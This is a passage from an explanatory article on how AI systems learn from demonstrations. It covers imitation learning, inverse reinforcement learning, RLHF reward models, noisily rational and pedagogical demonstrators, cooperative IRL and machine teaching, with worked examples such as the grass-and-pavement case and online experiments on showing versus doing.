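# How demonstrator expertise and teaching intent change what AI systems should learn

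## What a demonstration can tell a learner

Engineers train many AI systems on recorded examples of what people or other AI systems do. A demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour is recorded, such as a person steering a robot arm or an older chatbot whose answers train a newer one. What a system should learn from a demonstration depends on how well the demonstrator knows the task and whether the demonstrator was trying to teach it.

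*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a cook preparing raw chicken. When making dinner alone, the cook works as efficiently as possible while keeping raw juices off the other food. When a complete beginner is watching, the cook might make sure the beginner sees the hand-washing, because it signals that raw meat must not touch other ingredients. The cook washes in both cases. When the cook is alone, the washing is a step in the task, and the behaviour is a naturalistic demonstration, or doing. In front of the beginner, the washing is partly a message, which makes the behaviour a pedagogical demonstration, or showing.

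*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes instrumental actions, which aim to change the world, from belief-directed actions, which aim to change what an observer thinks. Most demonstrations have both aims. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn the knot and also wants the shoes tied. These aims can compete, because slow, exaggerated loops may help her learn but take longer to tie.

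### Three meanings of "expert"

An expert cook may not teach well or know what the learner already believes. Task expertise is how well the cook cooks, while teaching skill is how much a given learner gains from the cook's examples or explanations. Suppose a beginner thinks that rinsing a raw chicken under the tap makes it safe, when it mostly spreads bacteria around the sink. A cook who never rinses chicken can give a flawless demonstration without correcting this belief, since the beginner may not notice the missing step. A cook who knows about the belief will mention it.

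In *Those Who Understand*, the education researcher Lee Shulman (1986) distinguished knowledge of a subject from knowledge of the analogies, examples and explanations that make it comprehensible to others. He included knowledge of students' preconceptions in the second kind, but a teacher can know many good examples and still pick the wrong one because they have misjudged the pupil. Shulman thought subject knowledge alone was about as useless for teaching as technique without a subject, and he found that institutions had neglected one or the other. California's 1875 examination for elementary teachers gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching. A century later, one state's proposed categories for evaluating teachers left out subject matter.

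Knowledge doesn't guarantee good intent. Someone who has looked under two cups knows which one hides the sweet, but may still point to the other. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) therefore models a child who infers an informant's knowledge and helpfulness separately, while also learning about the world from what the informant tells them.

### How machines learn from people

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce demonstrated actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers collect pairs of situations and actions and adjust the system until its actions match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. Cloning suits skills that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical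 AI* (2026). Its weakness is that the data cover only situations the demonstrators encountered, and a small mistake can put the system in one they never did. Great skill can make this worse, since an expert who never drops the cup never shows how to recover it. One remedy is to let the system act and have the expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reason behind a demonstrator's actions by inferring, from their behaviour, the reward function they were maximising. A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A cooked dinner might be worth 10, a contaminated salad minus 50, and each minute of work minus 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward function and looking for behaviour that scores well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*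 (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains one common family of methods for doing this, which makes actions more probable when they turn out better than average.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the goal behind a demonstration, can help a system act in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system that has learned to avoid contamination can look for the tap, whereas an imitator that has learned to step left to the tap may step into a wall. But the goal can be hard to identify, because many different reward functions fit one evening's cooking. A cook who washes their hands after touching chicken may fear contamination or may simply hate sticky fingers. IRL also typically assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task, an assumption that Ho and colleagues question.

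Chatbots learn from people largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines imitation with a learned reward. It has a lot to correct. A language model fresh from its initial training merely continues text, so that, in an example from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the question "What is the capital of France?" may get more questions about capitals in reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard remedy in three stages:

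1. Engineers train the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts. In the original recipe people wrote most of these demonstrations.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

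According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe, on roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Developers now repeat the stages many times and add others, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. They also get much of the data from other models. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 began its post-training with about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o.

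Annotators in this pipeline both write answers and compare them. Writing a good proof and recognising one take overlapping but different skills. A person may be able to judge a proof well even if they could not have written it, or may miss an error in an answer that reads smoothly.

### Reading an action from an expert or a novice

Demonstrators slip, so a learner needs some model of imperfect choice. The usual one is the noisily rational demonstrator, also known as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

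P(action) ∝ exp(value / temperature)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. Value is the reward the demonstrator can expect from the action, and temperature sets the amount of noise. When the temperature is near zero, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the choice is close to random. Many papers write β for one divided by the temperature and treat it as a measure of how rational the person is.

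Suppose a cook with raw chicken on their hands can wash them, for a value of 2, or wipe them on a towel, for a value of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these values are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the cook washes with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The probability rises to 0.98 for an expert at temperature 0.25 and falls to 0.55, slightly above chance, for a novice at temperature 5.

A learner does not know the values and must infer them from what the cook does. It starts with two reward functions it considers equally likely, one in which washing beats wiping by a point and one in which wiping beats washing by a point because it is quicker. The cook washes. Under Bayes' rule, the learner favours each reward function in proportion to how probable it made that action. Its belief that washing is better rises from 50 to 98 per cent if the cook is the expert, but only to 55 per cent if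 the cook is the novice. The novice would have to wash on twenty independent occasions in a row to supply as much evidence as the expert supplies by washing once. A learner that mistakes the novice for the expert ends up 98 per cent sure on evidence that warrants 55. This is a simple case of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the demonstrator and the real one.

The probabilities in the formula depend only on the ratio of value to temperature, so doubling both leaves them unchanged. A careful cook with a mild preference can therefore behave identically to a careless cook with a strong one. Unless something else fixes the scale, the learner cannot tell skill from strength of preference by watching choices, and needs other information about who the demonstrator is.

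*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same formula covers both demonstrations and comparisons. A person comparing two answers can see both options, while a person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from everything they could have done instead. The learner has to guess what those alternatives were and, as Jeon and colleagues warn, may guess wrong. For example, it may infer that a novice cook decided against using a meat thermometer when the novice had never heard of one.

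For two options at temperature 1, the formula reduces to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Lambert gives the Bradley–Terry model as the standard basis for reward models in RLHF. Training adjusts the scores given to answers until the ones people chose are likely to be preferred. The standard version has no term for who made the choice, so a specialist's choice counts the same as a hurried beginner's.

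*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the formula, including that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond certain constraints taken from observed behaviour. The paper also points to other plausible models of noisy choice and argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models. Temperature represents random slips, but much of what novices get wrong is not random. A beginner who believes in rinsing chicken does it every time, which looks like a firm preference to a learner equipped only with this formula. Adjusting the temperature to the person may limit the damage, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues, but it does not correct for false beliefs.

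### Reading an action from a performer or a teacher

What a learner can infer from a demonstration depends on the demonstrator's intent to teach as well as their skill. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012) imagine someone looking for the best coffee in Paris. A tourist buys a cup at one café. Véronique, a local, buys one at another. Madeleine, also a local, buys one at a third, catches the searcher's eye and nods at the cup. The tourist probably chose at random. Véronique's choice is some evidence of good coffee, though she may just have been in a hurry. Madeleine's nod is the best evidence of the three, though she could still have bad taste.

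They quantify the idea using a box that has two buttons, A and B, and a light. Bob presses both buttons and the light comes on. The light may need only A, only B, or both together. These three explanations start out equally likely.

- If Bob pressed at random, each explanation keeps a probability of 1/3.
- If Bob knows the box and just wants light, "both together" rises to 1/2. He had to press both if the light needs both. Had A been enough, he could have pressed A alone or both, and would have pressed both only half the time.
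- If Bob knows the box and is teaching, "both together" rises to about 0.67. A teacher whose box needed only A would usually press A alone, because pressing both would leave the learner confused. If Bob and the learner keep reasoning about each other in this way, the probability goes to 1.

A literal learner treats Bob as only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes he chose his action to inform it. The pragmatic learner learns more from the same press if it is right about Bob, but it becomes overconfident if he only wanted light. It can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Someone who makes a toy squeak for fun leaves open whether the toy does anything else, but a teacher who demonstrates the squeak and stops gives the learner reason to think there is nothing more to find.

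All of this assumes that Bob understands the box. A sincere teacher who is wrong about it could do a pragmatic learner more harm than a performer who isn't trying to teach, because the learner assumes the teacher chose the example deliberately and with a correct understanding of the box.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Calculations like these prove what follows if demonstrators behave as described, but not that anyone behaves that way. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) reports a gap between its simulated teachers and its human ones, and suggests that a person who is trying to teach may only sometimes act like the teacher in the equations. Theorems and simulations about misjudged demonstrators have the same limit. Because the researcher sets the truth in advance, they can measure exactly how much a wrong assumption hurts learning, but not how often real systems make that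 mistake.

Experiments with people can test whether behaviour changes when someone sets out to teach, and whether the best performers make the best teachers. Most of these experiments have to use small tasks. Shulman observed that researchers always have to study questions far simpler than those that arise in practice, and colouring a grid or teaching a single lesson is quite different from a contractor's job of working through a hundred prompts. Robot studies have real people work with real machines, but a novice may do poorly because they struggle with the joystick rather than because they don't understand the task.

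Language-model experiments allow tighter control because a researcher can change the teacher, hold the rest of the training fixed and measure the student. But the teacher is often another model, whose errors need not resemble a person's. Its "intent" may be only a line in a prompt or a source label, which marks the kind of agent that produced a piece of training data. Company records show whom developers meant to hire as annotators and what instructions they gave, but not how well the annotators followed them. Measurements of expert and non-expert feedback give better evidence of annotation quality, since they can show where the two groups disagree and sometimes which group was right. To learn whether the disagreement changes the finished model, someone has to train a model on each group's judgments and compare the results.

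## Mathematical models of teaching by example

A teacher could illustrate even numbers with 2, 2 and 2, or with 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, and someone drawing even numbers at random, with replacement, would be equally likely to draw either. Ho and colleagues use this comparison to show that correct examples can still be bad ones, because a pupil who sees 2 three times will probably conclude that the lesson is about the number 2.

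The pupil's confidence in this conclusion depends on how the pupil thinks the numbers were chosen. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, compare a teacher's choices with two kinds of random choice. Suppose the pupil thinks "even numbers up to 202" (101 numbers) and "the number 2" are equally likely.

- In weak sampling, someone picks numbers at random and reports whether each one fits the concept. Three 2s, all reported as fitting, leave the pupil exactly where they started, because both concepts give 2 the same label.
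- In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the numbers that do fit. Three 2s are then certain if the concept is "the number 2" but have about one chance in a million if it is "even numbers", so the pupil all but rules out the even numbers.
- A teacher picks on purpose. A teacher with even numbers in mind can foresee the pupil's mistake and will avoid 2, 2, 2.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths turn the third case into a pair of equations:

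P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

P_learner(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to believe the right concept, and the exponent α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples. At α = 1 the teacher picks each example in proportion to how strongly the learner would then believe the right concept, and as α grows the teacher settles on the single best example. The second equation is Bayes' rule. For each concept, the learner estimates how likely a teacher with that concept in mind would have been to pick this example, and weights that likelihood by how plausible the concept was beforehand. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. This softer rule allows for small errors in the teacher's picture of the learner's beliefs,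 whereas always choosing the best example makes sense only if that picture is perfect.

The two equations are circular because each depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would believe, work out what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. The equations often have several solutions, so the result can depend on the starting point. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people may reach the same result, not that they do this calculation in their heads.

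Their simplest illustration is a game in which the teacher has a rectangle in mind and marks points on a board as inside or outside it. In the model's solution, a teacher with two inside points places them near opposite corners. A learner who expects this will draw the tightest rectangle around the two points, which makes corners the right choice for a teacher who anticipates that response. Points picked at random would usually fall in the middle and give the learner little information about the edges. An outside point is best placed just beyond one edge, where it rules out larger rectangles that extend past that edge.

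### From examples to demonstrations

A demonstration is a sequence of actions and takes effort, so a teacher can't pick one from a list as they would pick a number. Ho and colleagues adapt the equations in three steps. R stands for a reward function and "path" for everything the demonstrator does from start to finish.

1. **Doing.** P_Doing(path | R) is the probability that someone who only wants to do the task takes this path. At each step the demonstrator is noisily rational, and the value of an action, called Q, is the total reward to be had by taking it and then behaving as well as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the path.
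2. **Observing.** P_Observing(R | path) is what a literal learner would believe after watching. It comes from Bayes' rule, with P_Doing as the likelihood.
3. **Showing.** P_Showing(path | R) ∝ P_Observing(R | path)^α. The teacher favours paths that would lead the literal learner to the true reward function.

To keep the sums finite, the calculation includes only paths that are shorter than a set length and that a doer would have at least a small chance of taking.

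The third step produces behaviour that looks wasteful for the task. Suppose the true goal in a grid is up and to the right, and another possible goal is in the lower right corner. Going right and then up is as short as going up and then right, so a demonstrator who only wants to reach the goal has no preference. One who also wants to show which goal it is prefers to go up first, because early steps to the right would also be consistent with heading for the corner. When the penalty for extra steps is very small, the model even predicts loops, in which the demonstrator goes back to repeat a move that clearly indicates one goal.

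The showing formula allows loops because it doesn't directly penalize the teacher's effort. Effort matters only through what the observer would infer from it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* uses a version that does penalize effort directly. The demonstrator receives the ordinary reward for each step plus κ times the increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. At κ = 0 this is plain doing, and as κ rises the demonstrator gives up more of the task's reward to communicate the reward function. For example, a father tying his daughter's shoe while late for work has a low κ.

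### Grass and pavement

The same paper has an example small enough to solve by hand. A robot watches a person walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. The robot initially assigns equal probability to grass being allowed and forbidden. If grass is forbidden, the person keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a person who is only trying to reach the destination chooses each surface half the time.

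Suppose the person takes the pavement. A literal learner reasons that this was certain if grass is forbidden and had probability 1/2 if it is allowed, so its belief in "forbidden" is

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

Had the person taken the grass, the learner would have been sure that grass is allowed.

Now let the person be a teacher with α = 1 who wants this literal learner to get the right answer. When grass is allowed, walking on it would leave the learner with a belief of 1 in the truth, and walking on pavement would leave it with 1/3. The teacher picks in proportion to these numbers, so the probability of pavement is

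(1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

When grass is forbidden the teacher still always takes the pavement. A pragmatic learner, which knows that it is watching such a teacher, therefore ends up with a stronger belief after seeing pavement:

1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5

The learner sees the same walk along the pavement. But because it now assumes the demonstrator is teaching, it treats the absence of a walk across the grass as evidence that crossing the grass isn't allowed, since a teacher would probably have crossed it if it were.

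A more sophisticated teacher can aim at the pragmatic learner, a more sophisticated learner can expect this, and so on.

| Demonstrator | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Learner's belief in "forbidden" after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Teacher aiming at the literal learner | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Next round | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Round after that | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

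If the teacher has a 1/m chance of choosing pavement in one round when grass is allowed, the chance in the next round is 1/(m + 2). The beliefs therefore approach certainty slowly, passing 99 per cent only in the fiftieth row. In the limit, the teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so pavement certainly means "forbidden". The illustration in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* shows this limiting teacher.

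The learner reaches a strong conclusion sooner when the teacher tries harder to be informative. With α = 2, the first teacher squares the learner's beliefs before comparing them and takes the pavement only 1 time in 10 when grass is allowed. A well-informed pragmatic learner who sees the teacher take the pavement then assigns probability 10/11 to grass being forbidden. How strongly the learner should believe this therefore depends on how hard the person was trying to be informative, which the learner cannot tell from a single walk.

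The result also depends on the starting point. A code in which walking on the grass means "forbidden" and keeping to the pavement means "allowed" would also satisfy the two equations if the teacher and learner both adopted it. The calculation does not produce this code because it starts from a performer, who does not walk on forbidden grass.

### Teaching someone who is going to help

In these models, the teacher's goal is to be understood. People who instruct a robot usually have another goal, such as getting dinner made, and want to be understood because a robot that knows what they want will be more useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) derive teaching from this motive in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that in ordinary IRL the robot watches an expert work efficiently, which is often a poor way to learn. For example, someone making their morning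 coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate.

Cooperative IRL is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward at each step, and the reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. Each player sees what the other does, and play continues until the task ends. Because the robot's ignorance of θ lowers the reward for both, the human has a reason to inform the robot and the robot has a reason to watch the human closely, even though neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself.

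A toy problem shows how this changes an expert's demonstration. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. An expert who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, which expects this kind of expert, infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to the human, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

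The human does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while the self-contained expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that a human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not always to give them, and they advise designers to expect experienced users to depart from such demonstrations. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and in this game the gain is small, about 0.27 points on a total of 69 when averaged over all values of θ.

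The gains were clearer in a simulation with more to teach. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. The expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. An instructive demonstration gave up some reward to visit the other good areas too. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features to learn, instructive demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function and led to better behaviour, even though the robot was a literal learner, meaning it did not take into account that it was being taught.

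The same simulation varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing. One that expected perfection also did poorly, because many reward functions share the same perfect path and the human's demonstration could not distinguish between them. The robot did best when it expected a fairly good but imperfect demonstrator.

Solving such games exactly is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best pair of strategies needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ, which reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the computation required by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human has full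 information. In the larger problems this let them solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions accordingly, although nobody had programmed either behavior.

### When a pause is a message

The best pair of strategies in a cooperative game only helps if both players follow it, and people can't be programmed to do so. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) therefore replaces the ideal human with a noisily rational one, who is more likely to choose actions with a higher value, Q. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Q measures how well the human and robot can expect to do together, given what the robot currently believes. An action that corrects a false belief has a high Q even if it doesn't otherwise advance the task. The robot uses the same model to infer what the human wants from what they do. Because an action's value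 depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on the action's value, the two have to be solved together at every step, working backwards from the end of the task.

Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen where the human wants soup, which takes tomatoes and bread but no spinach. The robot initially infers that the plan is salad, and at the second turn the human waits. They compared two robots that see the same human actions. The literal robot assumes the human believes the robot already knows the recipe, and it fails to infer that the human wants soup. The pragmatic robot assumes the human knows the robot might be unsure. Someone who wanted salad would then probably have added the spinach, so the pragmatic robot switches to soup.

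The robot initially considered four recipes equally likely, and the share of meals that came out right depended on how noisy the human was. A higher β (the inverse of the temperature) means the human makes fewer mistakes.

| Simulated human | Standard IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

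The results in the right-hand column look better than they otherwise would for two reasons. The simulated humans behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed they would. The comparison also changes both partners at once, since the human in the standard column ignores what the robot is thinking, so the table does not separate the gain from the robot's interpretation from the gain from the human's teaching. The table does show that teaching works well only when the human makes fairly few mistakes. At β = 1, the human's mistakes obscure most of the signal, and a robot that tries to interpret them as teaching gains little.

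Fisac and colleagues also point out that a human and a robot can misunderstand each other if they follow different conventions. Suppose the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object, but the reverse works just as well if both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious code, so a robot that has computed the reverse would misread every request, however skilled and well-meaning the person is.

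### How few examples are enough

Computer scientists reached the same subject from another direction, by asking how many examples a good teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a set of concepts as the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any concept in the set. In symbols,

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (size of the smallest set of labelled examples that only c fits)

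The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, since the teacher must have enough examples for the hardest concept. The teacher may use a different set of examples for each concept.

If parcels have ten yes-or-no features and are sorted by a rule of the form "this feature and that feature", four of the 1,024 possible parcels are enough to teach the rule "fragile and heavy". Two, labeled "yes", are fragile and heavy but differ in all eight other features, which shows that those eight don't matter. A third is fragile but light, and a fourth is heavy but sturdy. Each is labeled "no", which shows that the rule requires both features. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the general formula for the number of examples needed, credited to Goldman and Kearns, as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where r is the number of features in the rule and n is the total number of features.

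The advantage over other ways of learning can be much larger. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the cut-off are labelled "no", and numbers at or above it are labelled "yes".

- From random examples it needs about 1,000, because the gap between neighbouring examples has to shrink to about a thousandth.
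- If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs about 10. Each question halves the remaining range, and ten halvings leave less than a thousandth.
- A teacher who knows the cut-off needs 2. For a cut-off of 0.3, the teacher can show 0.2995 with "no" and 0.3005 with "yes".

The teacher would still need only two examples if the learner had to be a million times more precise, because the teacher already knows the answer and only has to convey it. Both of the other methods would need more examples.

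Machine teaching is the general study of this problem. In the formulation that Xiaojin Zhu developed, and that Zhu and colleagues set out in their overview, the teacher chooses a training set D so as to

minimise TeachingRisk(model) + η × TeachingCost(D), where model = MachineLearning(D)

TeachingRisk measures how far the learner's model is from the one the teacher wanted, TeachingCost is usually the number of examples, and η is the weight given to TeachingCost. The optimisation is nested because the teacher has to work out which model the learner would learn from each training set they consider. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the learner must learn the target model exactly and TeachingCost is the number of examples.

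The formula also applies when the teacher is hostile. A spammer who knows how a filter updates itself can send it messages designed to move its threshold, and Zhu and colleagues treat this as machine teaching.

In the classic theory, the learner doesn't know that it is being taught and only discards concepts that contradict the examples. Later theorists have studied learners that expect a teacher, which can learn from fewer examples. In one version, the teacher and learner rank the possible concepts in the same order, and the learner expects the examples to rule out every concept ranked above the correct one. This is close to how the pragmatic learner on the pavement reasons, and it raises the buttons problem again in a sharper form. If the teacher and learner could agree on any code, they could number the concepts and the examples and use example 17 to mean concept 17, whatever example 17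 was. One example would always be enough, but this wouldn't really be teaching. Theorists therefore add rules against collusion, though they haven't agreed on a definition of it.

### Choosing demonstrations that pin down a reward

When the lesson is a reward function, the teacher has to begin by lowering their sights. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so no set of demonstrations can single out the true one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the learner end up with some reward function that makes it behave as well as the teacher. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of the square a robot stands on. Each time an expert picks action a over action b, the learner can conclude that

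weights · (features expected after a − features expected after b) ≥ 0

which cuts away part of the space of possible weights. What remains when every choice of the expert has made its cut is the set of weights under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

Some demonstrations by the same expert narrow down the expert's preferences much more than others. On a small grid with one grey square, a path that starts where the grey square is easy to avoid shows only that grey is no better than white. A path that starts in the top right corner and takes a longer route to avoid grey shows that grey is bad enough to justify the detour. That one demonstration conveys everything that the expert's full behaviour could. The demonstrator is equally skilled in both cases, and only the assigned starting point differs.

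Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed a way of choosing such demonstrations in 2012. Their teacher repeatedly picks the demonstration that most shrinks the volume of reward weights still consistent with what it has shown. It estimates that volume by sampling random points and counting how many remain consistent. Brown and Niekum found that this method often stops too early. If the teacher shows two equally good actions from the same square, the learner concludes that their values are exactly equal. That confines the weights to a flat slice, which has zero volume even when it still contains many different reward functions, so the method stops.

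Brown and Niekum's alternative lists the cuts that define the expert's behaviour, removes the redundant ones, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that produces the most missing cuts. On 20 random grids with eight features, it took about a second on average and chose an average of 17 single-step demonstrations. Learners trained on them picked a wrong action in under 1 per cent of squares. The older method, even with ten million random points, took almost three hours on average and chose about 8 demonstrations, and its learners picked a wrong action in 19 per cent of squares.

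They then built a pragmatic learner to match. It scores each candidate reward function on how well it explains the demonstrator's actions, as usual, and also on how close the demonstrations are to those an ideal teacher of that reward function would choose. The parameter λ sets how confident the learner is that it is being taught, and at λ = 0 it becomes a literal learner. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with 50 random reward functions, the pragmatic learner needed fewer demonstrations than a literal one. The demonstrations came from the same algorithm the learner used to model a teacher, so the test shows how much the learner benefits when its assumption about the teacher is correct, but doesn't measure the harm when it is wrong.

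*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier models to multiple environments and to feedback other than demonstrations. It compares demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, correcting the robot's path, and hitting an emergency stop. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most. One demonstration shows that the chosen action is better than every alternative at each step, while one comparison gives only one constraint on the reward function.

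With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons rank first in all but degenerate cases. Demonstrations show the best path from each starting point but don't show which of two bad paths is worse. A robot that has seen only perfect driving has no evidence on whether scraping a kerb is worse than being late, but a person can supply that evidence by comparing clips of bad driving.

Larian and colleagues also prove that no amount of feedback in one environment is enough if a second environment involves trade-offs that never arise in the first. For example, a household robot cannot learn how much its owner minds mud on the carpet in a house without carpets. Their algorithm therefore first chooses a small set of environments that together expose all the trade-offs, then chooses the feedback. They tested it on two families of 50 simulated worlds, holding back 10 in each family. The resulting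 reward functions led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the held-back worlds, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to serious mistakes. Demonstrations needed the fewest environments of any type of feedback, between four and six on average.

Random choice is a weak baseline, but in worlds with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops taught the robot more than randomly chosen comparisons, which the theory alone would not suggest. The stops came just before the robot stepped into the lava, the thing it most needed to learn about, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

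### What the teacher has to know

All these results depend on a teacher who knows the right answer and how the learner will respond to an example. Shafto and colleagues give the teacher the correct concept and the learner's prior beliefs. In cooperative IRL, the human knows θ and can follow the robot's beliefs as they change. Fisac and colleagues concede that a real person cannot see those beliefs, but they assume the person can infer them from the robot's actions, and they treat any error as part of the noise. Brown and Niekum's teacher knows the true reward function and the best behaviour under it, and Larian and colleagues' teacher also knows how every training environment works.

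An example from Zhu and colleagues shows what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner. The teacher wants to teach a line through the origin with slope 1 to a learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero. Given a single point (x, y), the learner estimates the slope as xy / (x² + c), where a larger c means more shrinkage. If c = 1, a point on the line such as (1, 1) would give an estimate of only 1/2, so the teacher shows (1, 2) instead, which gives exactly 1. But if the learner's c is actually 2, the same point gives 2/3, even though the teacher knows the true slope, because the teacher chose the point for a learner with c = 1.

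Teachers and learners can partly fix this problem. A teacher who is unsure about the learner can ask it a question and adjust the teaching based on its answer. A learner that knows what sort of pupil the teacher had in mind can correct for the mismatch, and in this example it can recover the right slope exactly. A learner that decides its teacher is teaching badly can start asking its own questions or explain what good examples look like. For instance, it can tell a person that the best way to teach a cut-off is to show a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above, even if it doesn't know where the cut-off is. The problem returns with a whole class, because usually no single set of examples is perfect for pupils who learn in different ways.

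A teacher's mistake about the task is harder to correct for, because neither α nor the temperature can represent a teacher who is sincere and careful but mistaken. Suppose the person on the pavement wrongly believes that the grass is forbidden and wants to teach the robot this. They will keep to the pavement every time. After watching one walk, a literal learner assigns a 67 per cent probability to the grass being forbidden, and a pragmatic learner assigns 80 per cent. After three walks, the probabilities are 89 and 98 per cent.

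## Experiments on how people show a task and how others learn from it

Models of teaching predict that someone who is trying to teach will take a different path to a goal from someone who is only trying to reach it. Ho and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing* with two online experiments. The researchers told every demonstrator the right answer, so the experiments varied the intent to teach while holding knowledge of the task fixed.

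### How people change a demonstration for an observer

In the first experiment, 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers excluded one worker because of missing data. They told some workers which goal held the reward and promised them a bonus for reaching it. They told the others to show a partner where the reward was, for a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, approaching from one particular side made it clearer which goal the worker was heading for. Workers who were showing a partner approached from that side on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for workers who were only doing the task.

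The careful approach wasn't strictly necessary, because walking into the goal already reveals it. People who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, where the model predicts no difference. They changed direction at least twice on an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26 for people who were not showing. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have swerved to signal "I am heading straight for this one". If so, a learner built on the model's equations would miss the signal.

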